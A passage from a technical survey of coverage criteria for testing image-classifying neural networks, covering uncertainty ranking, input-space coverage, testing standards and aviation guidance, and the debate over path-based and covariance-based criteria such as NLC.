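Developers often have far more pictures than they can afford to label. In that situation, they want to know which images to check first, because those are the most likely to reveal errors. A simple approach is to rank the images by how uncertain the network is about them. If *p<sub>c</sub>* is the probability that the network gives to class *c*, one common measure of uncertainty is the entropy

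−Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *p<sub>c</sub>* log *p<sub>c</sub>*

If a network assigns an image probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 across three classes, the prediction's entropy is 0.11. For a second image with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the entropy is 1.08, so a person should label the second image first. The calculation needs only the network's final output.

Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, compared this ranking with coverage on nine networks. They cite an earlier experiment in which the top 20 percent of ranked images contained more than 80 percent of the errors. For their own comparison, they collected large pools of natural and corrupted images, about 90,000 for each of the two classification tasks. To build a test set with a coverage criterion, they went through the pool in random order and kept an image only if it raised coverage, up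 to a limit of 10,000. They also built sets at random and sets from the most uncertain images. For the ResNet-32 networks, the shares of errors were:

| Task | Random choice | Surprise coverage (DSA) | Most uncertain images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 11.0% | 26.6% | 40.9% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 11.2% | 17.8% | 43.3% |
| Steering angle | 17.1% | Not applicable | 55.7% |

A steering network outputs no probabilities, so they measured its uncertainty by running it repeatedly with random neurons switched off and recording how much the steering angle varied.

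On digits and photographs, no criterion based purely on the network's structure was meaningfully better than random choice. The table leaves out neuron coverage because its scores were close to zero, presumably because those test sets stopped growing long before they reached 10,000 images. On the steering task, some structural criteria did better. Errors made up 35 percent of the test sets built with KMNC at *k* = 10, about twice the share in random ones, but KMNC at *k* = 3 gave no improvement.

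The ordering of the methods is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. For example, random choice gave only 11.4 percent errors for a small CIFAR-10 network, although the paper reports that the network misclassified 31 percent of its test images.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Can Coverage Criteria Guide Failure Discovery for Image Classifiers?*, give more encouraging evidence for some neuron-based measures. They examined 11 criteria using natural images, across six datasets and nine networks. The two kinds of surprise, along with SNAC and NBC, helped to rank images by how likely the network was to get them wrong. The same measures helped to find images unlike the training data, and SNAC and NBC did this faster and more effectively than surprise.

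All four measures detect unusual responses, which helps with ranking because networks tend to make more mistakes on unfamiliar pictures. That doesn't mean a test set with a SNAC of 30 percent reveals more faults than an equally large set with 20 percent. Wang and colleagues also found that criteria based on paths of neurons through the network correlated more strongly with test diversity than criteria that treat each neuron separately. The criteria's settings strongly affected the results.

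Ranking images by uncertainty can miss errors that the network makes confidently. If a network is 99 percent sure that a clown is a car, that picture will be near the bottom of the list. The most uncertain images may also resemble one another, so a tester could label hundreds of blurred sevens that all reveal the same weakness. Byun and colleagues found that test sets chosen by uncertainty usually matched the class proportions of the training data less closely than random ones did. Since such a set contains difficult images on purpose, its error rate is also a poor guide to how often the network will fail in use. Ranking by uncertainty is a good way to find errors with a limited budget, but it provides no criterion for when to stop testing.

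For retraining, the choice of images mattered much less. Byun and colleagues added 1,000 images to the training data of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-32. Its accuracy after retraining was 96.1 percent with random images, 95.9 to 96.2 percent with images chosen by the various coverage criteria, and 96.5 percent with the most uncertain images.

### Measuring coverage of the input space

Testers can also define coverage by the features that vary between inputs. Byun and colleagues proposed *manifold combination coverage*, which uses a separate network to compress each image to a few numbers. These might reflect, for example, the slant of a digit or the thickness of its strokes, although nobody chooses their meaning in advance. One version uses seven numbers and divides the range of each into five parts that contain equal shares of the training images. Coverage is the share of the 5<sup>7</sup> = 78,125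 possible combinations that the test set contains.

This measure gives the same value for every network trained on the same task, so developers don't have to recalculate it each time they change the network. A second network can also turn uncovered combinations into pictures. In one demonstration, Byun and colleagues left the twos and sixes out of a set of digits, and the second network turned some of the uncovered combinations into pictures of those digits. Such pictures are much easier to act on than a list of inactive neurons.

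On digits, the measure of input variety was no better than random choice at finding errors. On the steering task, errors made up 31 to 65 percent of the test sets it selected, compared with 16 to 17 percent of random sets. The steering images came from different circumstances than the training data, so there may have been more for the measure to detect.

*Input distribution coverage* uses the same kind of compression but requires only combinations of a few of the numbers at a time, which keeps the number of combinations manageable when there are more numbers, much as DeepCT does for neurons. It also discounts images too unlike the training data, so a picture of television static should not raise the score. Both measures can miss a fault that depends on a detail lost in the compression, such as a tiny mark on a traffic sign.

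### Predicting the share of faults that a test set finds

*TEASMA* (2023) tries to estimate how many faults a test set will reveal from its score on an adequacy measure, by calibrating the measure for a particular network. The researcher draws many subsets from the training data, on which the network's errors are already known, and records each subset's score and the share of faults it reveals. The researcher then fits a curve to these points and uses it to estimate the share for a new test set from its score alone. The curve also lets a tester interpret a threshold on the score as an estimated share of faults revealed, which isn't possible without calibration.

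One of the scores, the *mutation score*, comes from mutation analysis and reflects how well the test set distinguishes slightly altered copies of the trained network, called mutants, from the original. Altering a trained network takes much less computation than retraining it on corrupted data for every mutant, though each test still has to run on all the mutants.

A mutation score could predict faults because some images lie close to the border between two classes. A small change in the weights can change the network's prediction on these images, and the original network is also more likely to misclassify them. If this is the main reason, mutation analysis measures something similar to uncertainty, and researchers should check whether it predicts faults any better than entropy, which takes much less compute.

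*TEASMA* reports accurate predictions from the mutation score, input distribution coverage and the DSA version of surprise coverage. The DSA result is surprising because DSA had no significant positive correlation with faults in any of Aghababaeyan's 30 settings. Test-set size could explain the difference. Aghababaeyan's team compared only sets of equal size, whereas a curve fitted to sets of different sizes can predict well simply because larger sets have higher scores and contain more faults. Checking the predictions separately at each size would show whether this is the explanation.

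The calibration also assumes that errors on new images resemble those on the training data, so the estimate leaves out failures in conditions that the training data lacks.

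## 2020 to 2026: coverage in testing standards and safety guidance

Neuron coverage entered professional guidance in 2020, when the international standards bodies ISO and IEC included it in a report on testing AI systems. A 2021 training course for software testers also covered it. Aviation engineers had already used structural coverage for decades, but for a purpose that is hard to apply to neurons.

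### Six criteria in a technical report

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (2020), lists six coverage criteria for neural networks: neuron coverage, threshold coverage, sign change coverage, value change coverage, sign-sign coverage and layer coverage. Sun and colleagues introduced sign-sign coverage in 2018. None of the six shares a name with a DeepGauge criterion.

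The report is mainly for testers who are new to AI. The six criteria and a short clause on their effectiveness take up about two of its 52 pages. ISO does not allow technical reports to contain requirements, so this one does not require testers to reach any coverage value. ISO/IEC still listed it as published when a periodic review closed in March 2026.

Johner Institute, a consultancy, objected that the report does not explain how valid the measures are for different kinds of input or network. It also criticised the rule that a neuron counts as activated when its output is above zero. The rule works for the activation function that turns negative sums into zero, but the sigmoid, another common function, always gives a number above 0 and below 1. Any single image would therefore give 100 percent neuron coverage in a network of sigmoid neurons.

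### What certified testers learn

The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB) writes syllabuses and exams for professional testers. Dussa-Zieger, Henschelchen and colleagues (2021) wrote the first version of its AI-testing syllabus, which replaced three older ones from other organisations. An ISTQB presentation of the course (2023) gives neuron coverage and threshold coverage as examples of the measures taught. These two are also the first measures in the ISO/IEC report.

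The second version of the syllabus appeared in April 2026. ISTQB's *CT-AI Version 2.0* describes a cut from 11 chapters to 7 and new material on generative AI. Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus*, still include coverage but give it less than one page of 93, naming neuron coverage, *k*-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) and neuron boundary coverage (NBC).

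The 2020 report defines neuron coverage with a threshold of zero, while the 2026 syllabus has the tester specify the threshold. The same test suite can therefore get very different scores under the two documents.

The syllabus's other two definitions also differ from those in *DeepGauge*. For KMNC, the syllabus divides each neuron's *possible* range of outputs into sections, whereas *DeepGauge* divides the range observed on the training data. Many neurons have no upper limit on their output, so it is unclear where the last section should end. For NBC, the syllabus takes the share of neurons that leave their training range in either direction, while *DeepGauge* counts the regions above and below the range separately. In the earlier four-neuron layer, only neuron 3 left its range, so NBC is 1/4 under the syllabus and 1/8 under *DeepGauge*.

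The syllabus's section on coverage sets no target, which makes these discrepancies less important. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues write that the measures "can be helpful", mainly by revealing untested areas that may hide defects, so that testers can design inputs to exercise them. They add that few commercial tools support the measures. They also warn that structural coverage alone does not guarantee that a network will cope with real-world variation, because the network may produce the right activations for the wrong reasons. For example, a network might recognise cows by the grass behind them, and pictures of cows in fields would activate its neurons without exposing the problem. The syllabus therefore tells testers to use other techniques too, such as adversarial and metamorphic testing.

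According to the syllabus, coverage describes a test suite and can guide the search for more tests, but high coverage is not enough. The last point is reasonable, but the section doesn't mention any of the experiments on whether coverage-guided tests find more faults. Its advice about inactive neurons also needs a caveat, because at a high threshold even the full MNIST test set left many neurons uncovered in Pei and colleagues' accurate digit networks. A tester who treated every uncovered neuron as a warning would get many warnings about networks that work well.

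The ISTQB AI Testing exam seems to test knowledge of definitions more than judgement, at least on this topic. In one question in ASTQB's *ISTQB AI Testing v2.0 Sample Exam Answers* (2026), candidates must name a coverage measure from its description.

### What coverage is for in aviation software

DO-178C, published in 2011, is the main guidance for approving software on aircraft. It calls for MC/DC where a failure could be catastrophic, branch coverage one level below, and statement coverage one level below that. Engineers working under DO-178C write tests from the requirements, not to raise coverage, and then measure coverage to see which code the tests left unexercised.

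Ashmore and Banks (2021), in *The Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures*, explain what an engineer can learn from a gap. The two work at Dstl, the research laboratory of Britain's defence ministry, though their slides do not represent the ministry's policy. The bus-fare program shows their reasoning. Suppose that someone has corrected its fault and that it now looks like this:

```python
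def fare(age, student):
    price = 10
    if age < 18 or student:
        price = 5
    if age > 65:
        price = 5
    return price
```

The written rule still mentions only passengers under 18 and students. The tests for the schoolgirl, the child, the undergraduate and the driver all pass, but none of them runs the line that gives older passengers a discount. If the company offers this discount but forgot to write it down, the requirements need correcting. If the programmer invented it, the line should be removed. If the rule appears in another part of the requirements that the tester overlooked, the suite needs a test with a 70-year-old passenger.

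Coverage cannot reveal a feature that the programmer left out, such as a promised discount, but requirements-based tests can. When these tests pass and cover all the code, engineers have some confidence that the requirements describe both what the software does and what it doesn't do. Ashmore and Banks note that the code may still contain errors.

### An inactive neuron has no requirement

Suppose a network has to recognise pedestrians and neuron 4,017 stays below the threshold on every test. An engineer would have to ask the same questions as for the unexplained discount, but could not answer them because no requirement covers neuron 4,017 and there is nothing to compare it with. Removing the neuron might be harmless, or it might make the network miss people in wheelchairs. The engineer could look for a picture that activates it, but could not tell from the neuron's number what that picture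 should show.

Ashmore and Banks list four conditions that make coverage work for ordinary software: the requirements are complete, engineers can break them down until each corresponds to a piece of code, behaviour follows closely from the structure of the code, and coverage takes little effort to measure. They conclude that none of the four holds for neural networks. People use networks mainly for problems that nobody can specify completely. Engineers may be able to split "recognise pedestrians" into requirements for adults, children and cyclists, but not into requirements for individual neurons. The link between a neuron's activation and the network's behaviour is also indirect.

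The fourth condition could cause trouble in practice because chips that run networks at high speed may not make individual neurons' outputs available. An engineer could measure them on an ordinary computer instead, but rounding differences between the two machines can change some of the network's answers, as Odena and Goodfellow's experiment with 16-bit numbers suggests.

Full coverage would be just as hard to interpret. Suppose an attacker has trained a road-sign network to classify any stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign. In aircraft software, coverage analysis should reveal this kind of unrequested behaviour. But the network could detect the sticker with neurons that also respond to yellow signs, so ordinary test pictures would activate all of those neurons without revealing the backdoor. Ashmore and Banks suggest dedicated methods for detecting such backdoors.

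Ashmore and colleagues conclude that current neuron-based measures cannot provide the same confidence as requirements-based coverage. Their conclusion is somewhat more credible because Ashmore also co-authored the 2019 journal version of Sun and colleagues' criteria, which tried to adapt MC/DC to neural networks.

### One input can satisfy MC/DC

An engineer could instead apply MC/DC to the code that runs the network, as for any other aircraft software. This turns out to be easy, and the result says almost nothing about the network. The following function calculates one layer:

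```python
def layer(inputs, weights):
    outputs = []
    for neuron in weights:
        total = sum(w * x for w, x in zip(neuron, inputs))
        if total > 0:
            outputs.append(total)
        else:
            outputs.append(0)
    return outputs
```

The code's only `if` has a single condition, so MC/DC requires only that it come out both true and false. The loop runs this `if` once for every neuron. For example, if two neurons have weights (0.8, −0.5) and (−0.3, 0.2) and both receive the inputs 1.0 and 0.6, their totals are 0.5 and −0.18, so a single test covers both outcomes.

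A real layer has hundreds or thousands of neurons, and nearly any picture will make some totals positive and others negative. Replacing the trained weights with random numbers would normally leave coverage at 100 percent, although the network could no longer recognise anything. If the programmer replaces the `if` with a built-in function that returns the larger of the total and zero, this code has no decision left to cover.

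The figure also depends on how the programmer writes the code. Replacing the loop with a separate `if` for every neuron would give the same outputs, but MC/DC would then require every neuron to be positive on one test and negative or zero on another. This is much more demanding and close to a criterion based on neuron activations, but it still would not connect any neuron to a requirement.

Testing the code is still worthwhile, since a programmer can mix up two layers or mishandle a damaged image file. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025), places this under unit testing, which typically examines code below the level of the AI model. Structure-based techniques at this level test pieces of code, not the whole model. Two further levels test the data and the model itself for problems such as bias and incorrect answers.

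TS 42119-2 is a technical specification, so unlike the 2020 report, it contains requirements. For example, testing must follow ISO's general standard for test processes. The specification tells organisations to identify their system's risks first and then choose suitable tests. A test technique and its matching coverage measure are one possible response to a risk, and reviewing the training data is another.

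### Covering the operating conditions

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops vision systems for aircraft, proposed *learning assurance* in two reports from 2020 and 2021. This approach adds evidence about the data and the training process to the usual evidence about code. In later concept papers, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which the system will operate (its operational design domain) and to show that their data are complete and representative of those conditions. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, also covers safety requirements for datasets.

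Complete data have no gaps, while representative data contain each condition about as often as it occurs in use. Making data more complete can make them less representative. A test set with as many pictures of snow at dusk as of sunshine at noon may be complete, but its overall error rate would be a poor estimate of how often a car in Spain makes mistakes.

If a team defines three times of day, four kinds of weather and three kinds of road for a driving network, there are 36 combinations. Test pictures that include 27 of them give 75 percent coverage. If snow at dusk on a country road is missing, the team knows what to film. The operating conditions are also part of the requirements, so the team can trace this gap to a requirement, which it can't do for an uncovered neuron.

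One picture per combination is not enough, though. If a network makes mistakes in 1 percent of foggy scenes, 50 independent foggy pictures have about a 60 percent chance of revealing no mistakes. With 300 pictures, the chance falls to 5 percent. How much a team can conclude about a condition it has covered therefore depends on the number of pictures. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues say more generally that AI systems often need statistical testing.

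People also have to think of the conditions, and a list of weather and road types would not include the people painted on a bus that the reviewer at Foretellix mentioned. Ashmore and Banks point to earlier work that widens the scope beyond normal operation, to inputs that arrive after another part of the system has failed and inputs from an attacker. A cracked lens would belong to the first group and a doctored road sign to the second. The wider scope helps, but nobody can list everything that might appear in front of a car.

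Neuron activations may help here because they do not depend on anyone's list. Ashmore and Banks suggest that coverage measures could be used, among other things, to compare a network's activations in operation with a benchmark. The car could then slow down or alert the driver when the pattern is unusual. Wang and colleagues found that SNAC and NBC help to identify images unlike the training data, which gives this idea some support.

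There is less support for two of their other suggestions, choosing between equally accurate networks by coverage and using coverage to decide which training data to collect. Dong and colleagues, who compared networks, and Byun and colleagues, who ran a retraining experiment, found little benefit from higher coverage.

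## 2020 to 2026: redesigned coverage criteria and their critics

In response to the negative results, researchers changed what coverage criteria measure. Neuron coverage gives every neuron equal weight and counts each one separately. Newer criteria focus on the neurons that influence a decision, or on how neurons act together. The most ambitious, Neural Coverage (NLC), measures how widely each layer's outputs vary instead of counting activated neurons.

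### Finding the neurons that matter

Two of the new criteria rely on *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which explains a network's answer by tracing it backwards. The method starts with the score of the winning class and divides it among the neurons of the layer before, according to how much each contributed. It then divides each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, and continues in this way to the pixels. If *x<sub>i</sub>* is the output of neuron *i*, *w<sub>ij</sub>* the weight that neuron *j* in the next layer gives it, and *R<sub>j</sub>* the relevance of neuron *j*, then

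*R<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> (*x<sub>i</sub>w<sub>ij</sub>* / Σ<sub>*h*</sub> *x<sub>h</sub>w<sub>hj</sub>*) · *R<sub>j</sub>*

The shares in every layer add up to the original score. Suppose that a network gives "car" a score of 2.0, and that four neurons feed this score:

| Neuron | Output | Weight | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
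| 4 | 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 |

Neuron 3 is more active than neuron 2 but matters less, and neuron 4 counts against "car".

*Importance-driven coverage* picks the most relevant neurons in one layer, divides each neuron's outputs into levels of activity and counts the combinations of levels that a test suite produces. (Its abbreviation, IDC, also stands for input distribution coverage.) Twelve neurons with three levels each have 531,441 possible combinations. The criterion did not reliably predict errors in the Tianjin team's experiment.

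### Paths through the network

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, proposed *neuron path coverage*, which uses relevance in every layer. They compare a network's decision to the path that a program takes through its branches. Their method has five steps:

1. For each training image, take the most relevant neurons in each layer until their combined relevance exceeds a fraction α of the class score. Together, these neurons form the image's critical path. In the example above, α = 0.8 requires more than 1.6, so neurons 1 and 2 are on the path.
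2. Sort the training images by the class that the network gives them, and divide each class into groups with similar paths.
3. Build a typical path for each group from the neurons that appear in most of its members' paths.
4. Compare the path of a new test with every typical path for its predicted class, one layer at a time. The similarity is the number of neurons that the two paths share, divided by the number that appear in either.
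5. Divide the range of similarities into buckets and count how many the test suite fills.

With *n* classes, *k* groups per class, *L* layers and *m* buckets, the coverage is

SNPC(*T*) = (number of buckets filled) / (*n* · *k* · *L* · *m*)

If a test's path includes neurons 1 and 2 in some layer and the typical path includes neurons 1, 2, 3 and 5, their similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. If the range of possible similarities is divided into 200 buckets, the test fills the hundredth. A second version, ANPC, takes the outputs of the neurons along the typical path and measures how far they are from the same neurons' outputs for a similar training image.

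Xie's team first checked whether the critical paths affect the network's predictions. Across five networks, switching off the neurons on an image's path changed the prediction for 95.8 to 100 percent of the training images. Switching off all the other neurons, which were the majority in every network, changed it for at most 12.5 percent. This is much better evidence that the criterion measures something the network uses than anyone had offered for counting single neurons above a threshold.

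Xie and colleagues also tested whether higher coverage goes with more errors. They took 1,000 correctly classified images and replaced between 1 and 10 percent of them with errors, either natural ones or PGD examples. Both versions of path coverage generally rose with the number of errors, and did so more steadily than neuron coverage, importance-driven coverage and the other criteria. But the researchers rescaled every criterion's changes to a common range, so the published curves show the direction of a change and not whether it was large enough to be useful.

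They also report that path coverage is higher when a network's predictions are spread more evenly over the classes. For SNPC, the average correlation was 0.61 for suites of 100 images and 0.87 for suites of 500. Some of this correlation is guaranteed by the formula, because a test can fill buckets only for its predicted class. If a network with ten classes labels every image an eight, SNPC cannot exceed 10 percent, regardless of the paths. A tester could detect the same imbalance by counting the predictions for each class. This link to class balance may also help explain why Wang and colleagues later found that path-based criteria were more closely related to test diversity than single-neuron criteria were.

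*Causality-aware coverage* uses statistical independence tests to look for causal links between neurons, according to *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a neuron for wheels and a neuron for number plates often respond together because both receive input from an earlier neuron that responds to metal. Among images on which the metal neuron has the same output, the other two may no longer vary together. The test then finds no direct link between them, but keeps the links from the metal neuron to each. The criterion therefore addresses the objection that neurons do not work alone. However, independence tests need a lot of data, so they could miss a link if the test suite is small.

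### Eight requirements and one formula

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, a paper they presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2023, began by listing what a coverage criterion for networks should do:

1. Describe a neuron's output as a continuous number, not as on or off.
2. Capture how neurons vary together.
3. Measure how the outputs of a whole layer are distributed.
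4. Respond to density, so that rare outputs count even if they lie within the normal range.
5. Make use of what the training data reveal about the network.
6. Run as matrix operations, which modern hardware performs quickly.
7. Update cheaply when a new test arrives.
8. Leave no settings for the user to choose.

The fourth requirement addresses a gap in SNAC and NBC, which increase only when a neuron's output leaves its training range. If a layer's outputs form two dense clusters, an input whose output falls in the empty space between them is unusual, but it may not increase either measure.

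The researchers judged that NLC meets all eight of their requirements and that none of twelve earlier criteria does. This is unsurprising, since they designed NLC to satisfy their own list. The list also does not require a criterion to indicate when to stop testing.

NLC is based on *covariance*, which measures how two quantities vary together. For each input, take the difference between each neuron's output and its average, multiply the two differences, and average the products over all inputs. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. For a network whose layer *l* has *m<sub>l</sub>* neurons,

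NLC(*T*) = Σ<sub>*l*</sub> (1/*m<sub>l</sub>*²) · Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> |cov<sub>*l*</sub>(*i*, *j*)|

In the four-neuron layer from the DeepXplore example, the outputs were 0, 2, 4 and 1 on input A and 3, 0, 6 and 0 on input B. Neuron 1 averages 1.5, so it is 1.5 below its average on A and 1.5 above it on B, and its variance is 2.25. The full set of covariances is:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
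|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 2.25 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −0.75 |
| Neuron 2 | −1.5 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Neuron 3 | 1.5 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Neuron 4 | −0.75 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

Without their signs, the entries add up to 16. Dividing by 4² gives this layer an NLC of 1.

NLC took 4.4 seconds to process 10,000 small photographs on a ResNet, compared with 2.3 seconds for neuron coverage and 432.5 seconds for the DSA version of surprise coverage. The program keeps only a running average and the covariances, so it doesn't have to revisit earlier tests. However, the covariance table grows with the square of a layer's width, reaching a million entries for 1,000 neurons.

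### Real photographs and noisy copies

To test NLC, Yuan and colleagues built test suites that they could rank in advance. They expected 10,000 different photographs to be more diverse than any number of noisy copies of 100 photographs, and they measured how much each suite added to the coverage of the training data. These are the results for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10:

| Criterion | 10,000 different photographs | 100,000 noisy copies | 10,000 noisy copies |
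|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, *t* = 0.75 | 2.15% | 4.54% | 2.52% |
| KMNC, *k* = 100 | 8.52% | 28.37% | 26.96% |
| Surprise coverage, LSA (buckets) | 44 | 69 | 83 |
| NLC | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

Only NLC puts the real photographs first. It did the same for two other image classifiers, for all three on ImageNet, and for a language network that judged film reviews. (Researchers have since applied NLC to transformers as well.)

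The older criteria count everything that any test has reached, so they favour the noisy copies, each of which may add to the total. NLC is based on averages, which barely change when a copy's outputs lie close to existing ones. This is an advantage because differences in test-suite size have often confused comparisons between criteria.

A second experiment used BigGAN, a network that generates pictures of a requested class from random numbers. NLC was 654 for 3,200 inputs covering all ten CIFAR-10 classes and 281 for 16,000 inputs covering only five. Neuron coverage at *t* = 0.75 was higher for the larger, five-class suite. When suites were the same size, however, neuron coverage was also higher for the one with more classes, as the Tianjin team's findings would suggest.

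The evidence on whether NLC tracks errors is harder to interpret. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the ordinary test images raised NLC by 1.0. Adversarial versions of the training images raised it by 2.4 if they came from the CW attack and by 22.9 if they came from PGD. Yuan's team took this as evidence of a strong link between NLC and the ability to reveal faults. But PGD raised NLC almost ten times as much as CW, even though both attacks fooled the network more than 98 percent of the time. NLC seems to respond to how far an attack pushes the neurons' outputs, which is only loosely related to the number of errors.

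Yuan and colleagues tried to rule out a similar explanation for the other criteria. They applied attacks to 1,000 test images and kept only the changes that did not alter the network's answers. Because these images were few and revealed no errors, the researchers expected them to produce less coverage than the full test set. NLC gave the expected result in all six cases, with values of 0.20 and 0.13 for the ResNet, but SNAC, NBC and surprise coverage often did not. However, changes too weak to alter an answer may also shift neuron activations less, so NLC could give the expected result without measuring errors.

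### Guiding a search with NLC

The strongest evidence for NLC comes from fuzzing. Yuan's team started with 1,000 images and changed them repeatedly, for example by rotating, blurring or brightening them. At each step, the guided search tried up to 50 changes and kept the first that raised coverage and stayed within a size limit. The random search accepted the first change it tried. Some of the results for ResNet-50 were:

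| Guidance | Errors on CIFAR-10 | Errors on ImageNet | Different wrong answers on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random) | 4,730 of 10,000 images | 6,448 of 10,000 images | 595 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,063 of 1,817 images | 3,309 of 4,157 images | 672 |
| Top-*k* neuron patterns | 5,983 of 9,380 images | 7,190 of 10,000 images | 711 |
| NLC | 8,716 of 10,000 images | 9,975 of 10,000 images | 732 |

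NLC found far more errors than random search, a baseline many earlier studies of guided tools omitted. The random search could also build on its own altered images, so accumulated changes do not explain the gap. It remains unclear whether covariance matters, because the NLC-guided search can reject up to 49 changes before accepting one, which favours changes with a strong effect on the network. A search that kept changes with a large effect on the neurons' outputs might do as well.

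The last column gives some support to the old claim that neuron coverage brings variety. Neuron coverage led to about half as many ImageNet errors as random search, but those errors included a wider range of wrong answers. The two aren't directly comparable, because random search had no limit on how much it could change an image, and the network may put badly distorted images into the same few classes. NLC's images scored slightly better for naturalness than random search's on the Inception Score and FID, but these are the same imperfect measures that Harel-Canada and colleagues used.

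### A score that can fall

In 2026, Kim and colleagues argued that NLC should not count as a coverage criterion. Kim and co-author Yoo had a stake in the dispute because they had helped develop surprise coverage, which NLC had outperformed. But anyone can check their main objections with simple arithmetic.

They expect a coverage criterion to be *monotonic*, so that adding tests never lowers its value. Suppose two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, so the average is 0 and the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5. The larger suite scores lower even though it contains every test in the smaller one and may reveal more errors.

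Yuan and colleagues had noticed this problem, so their program updates the value only when it rises. Kim's team showed that the result then depends on the order of the tests:

| Order of the tests | Variance after the first two | Final variance |
|---|---|---|
| +10 and −10, then +5 and −5 | 100 | 100, because the program ignores the second pair |
| +5 and −5, then +10 and −10 | 25 | 62.5 |

The same four tests can therefore score 100 or 62.5, depending on their order. The correction prevents NLC from falling as tests are added, but makes it depend on the order of the tests. Neuron coverage cannot fall and does not depend on order, because a neuron stays covered once any test has activated it.

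Kim and colleagues measured this effect by running complete test sets through three networks in 20 random orders. The gap between the highest and lowest NLC was 0.84 to 4.22 percent on CIFAR-10 and 7.46 to 10.42 percent on ImageNet. Such gaps could not reverse Yuan's ranking of real photographs above noisy copies, because those scores differed by a factor of two or much more. But they could reverse the ranking of two similar suites, or make a developer think a suite had become worse when only the order of its files had changed.

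NLC also has no upper limit, so testers cannot set a percentage target or tell what share of the work is done. Yuan and colleagues accept this and advise developers to push the value as high as they can. They suggest that once the value is stable, testers have explored nearly all of the network's behaviour. Relying on this is risky. In the example with four tests, the tests at +5 and −5 would leave the value stable at 100 even if the network failed on both. However, neuron coverage shows that a known maximum does not guarantee a good stopping rule either.

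NLC's main strength is that, as an average, it does not rise merely because a suite is large. Adding thousands of near-copies can therefore leave it unchanged, but adding ordinary tests can lower it, so the uncorrected value is better for describing a finished suite than for tracking progress. Kim's team accept that NLC could still be useful for comparing suites or guiding a search if its lack of monotonicity is dealt with.

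### What the sum leaves out

Kim and colleagues also object to summing the covariances, because very different relationships between neurons can give the same total. In their example, three neurons each have a variance of 4. In one case, neuron 2 has a covariance of 1 with each of neurons 1 and 3. In the other, neurons 1 and 3 have a covariance of 2, and neuron 2 varies independently. The entries of the covariance matrix add up to 16 in both cases.

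The sum can even be higher when the neurons' outputs are less varied. If two neurons each have a variance of 4 and vary independently, the four covariances add up to 8. If they always rise and fall together by the same amount, the sum is 16, so NLC doubles although the second neuron adds no new information.

Kim's team suggest using the determinant of the covariance table instead. It measures the volume over which the outputs spread, much as geometric diversity does for image features. For the two neurons, it would be 16 when they vary independently and 0 when they move together, which is the more sensible order. But a single neuron with a constant output makes the determinant zero for the whole layer. The determinant also takes longer to calculate and, as Kim's team acknowledge, does not solve the problems with monotonicity and the missing maximum.

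Adding up the layers also lets those with large outputs dominate the total. If one layer's outputs are ten times as large as another's, its covariances are a hundred times as large. Kim's team found that the last layer supplied more than 89 percent of the total, so the criterion mostly measured that layer, although it was meant to reflect every layer. They recommend reporting each layer separately, just as coverage tools for ordinary software report each file separately.

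### Was the right answer known in advance?

Yuan's experiments judged the criteria by whether they ranked test suites in an expected order. Kim and colleagues reply that nobody had established that order, because coverage, diversity and the ability to reveal faults differ. A single test that crashes a program usually covers less code than a large suite that passes. Similarly, a suite of adversarial examples can reveal many errors and still leave most ordinary situations untested.

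This objection is sound and weakens the comparison between criteria. The comparison assumes that a more spread-out suite must have higher coverage, which favors NLC because NLC measures spread.

The experiments that Kim's team offer as counterexamples are less convincing. They compared the average distribution of neuron activations for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with that for noisy copies of 100 images, and found the two almost identical, even when they chose the 100 at random. But a sample can match the average of a full set and still miss its rarest members. The 10,000 different images are more diverse than noisy copies of 100 in the sense that matters to most testers.

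The team used 101 mutants of a CIFAR-10 network as faults. The ordinary test set killed 44 of them, and a version with adversarial changes that left the original network's answers intact killed 46. Yuan and colleagues had treated such images as weak tests, but this result suggests that they are not, perhaps because they lie closer to the border between two classes. However, the difference is only two mutants, and Kim's team seem to have altered the whole test set, whereas Yuan's weak suite contained a tenth as many images.

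Kim and colleagues propose a better way to compare criteria. Researchers would build a series of test suites, each containing all the tests of the one before, and see how the criteria respond as the suites get stronger. They also want researchers to judge criteria by real faults from development, or by planted faults until a good collection of real ones exists. They do not object to the design of Yuan's fuzzing experiment, which did not depend on ranking suites.

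### Pathways chosen with the help of failures

In *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023) reported a much closer link between coverage and failure than any of these studies. They found correlations of 0.90 to 1 between the coverage of critical pathways and failed tests. Like Xie's team, they used relevance propagation, but their aim was to find the neurons responsible for a network's mistakes.

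They borrowed a technique from ordinary debugging, which suspects a line of code if failing tests run it more often than passing tests do. One of their three formulas, called Tarantula, compares the share *f* of wrongly classified inputs that activate a neuron with the share *p* of correctly classified inputs that do:

suspiciousness = *f* / (*f* + *p*)

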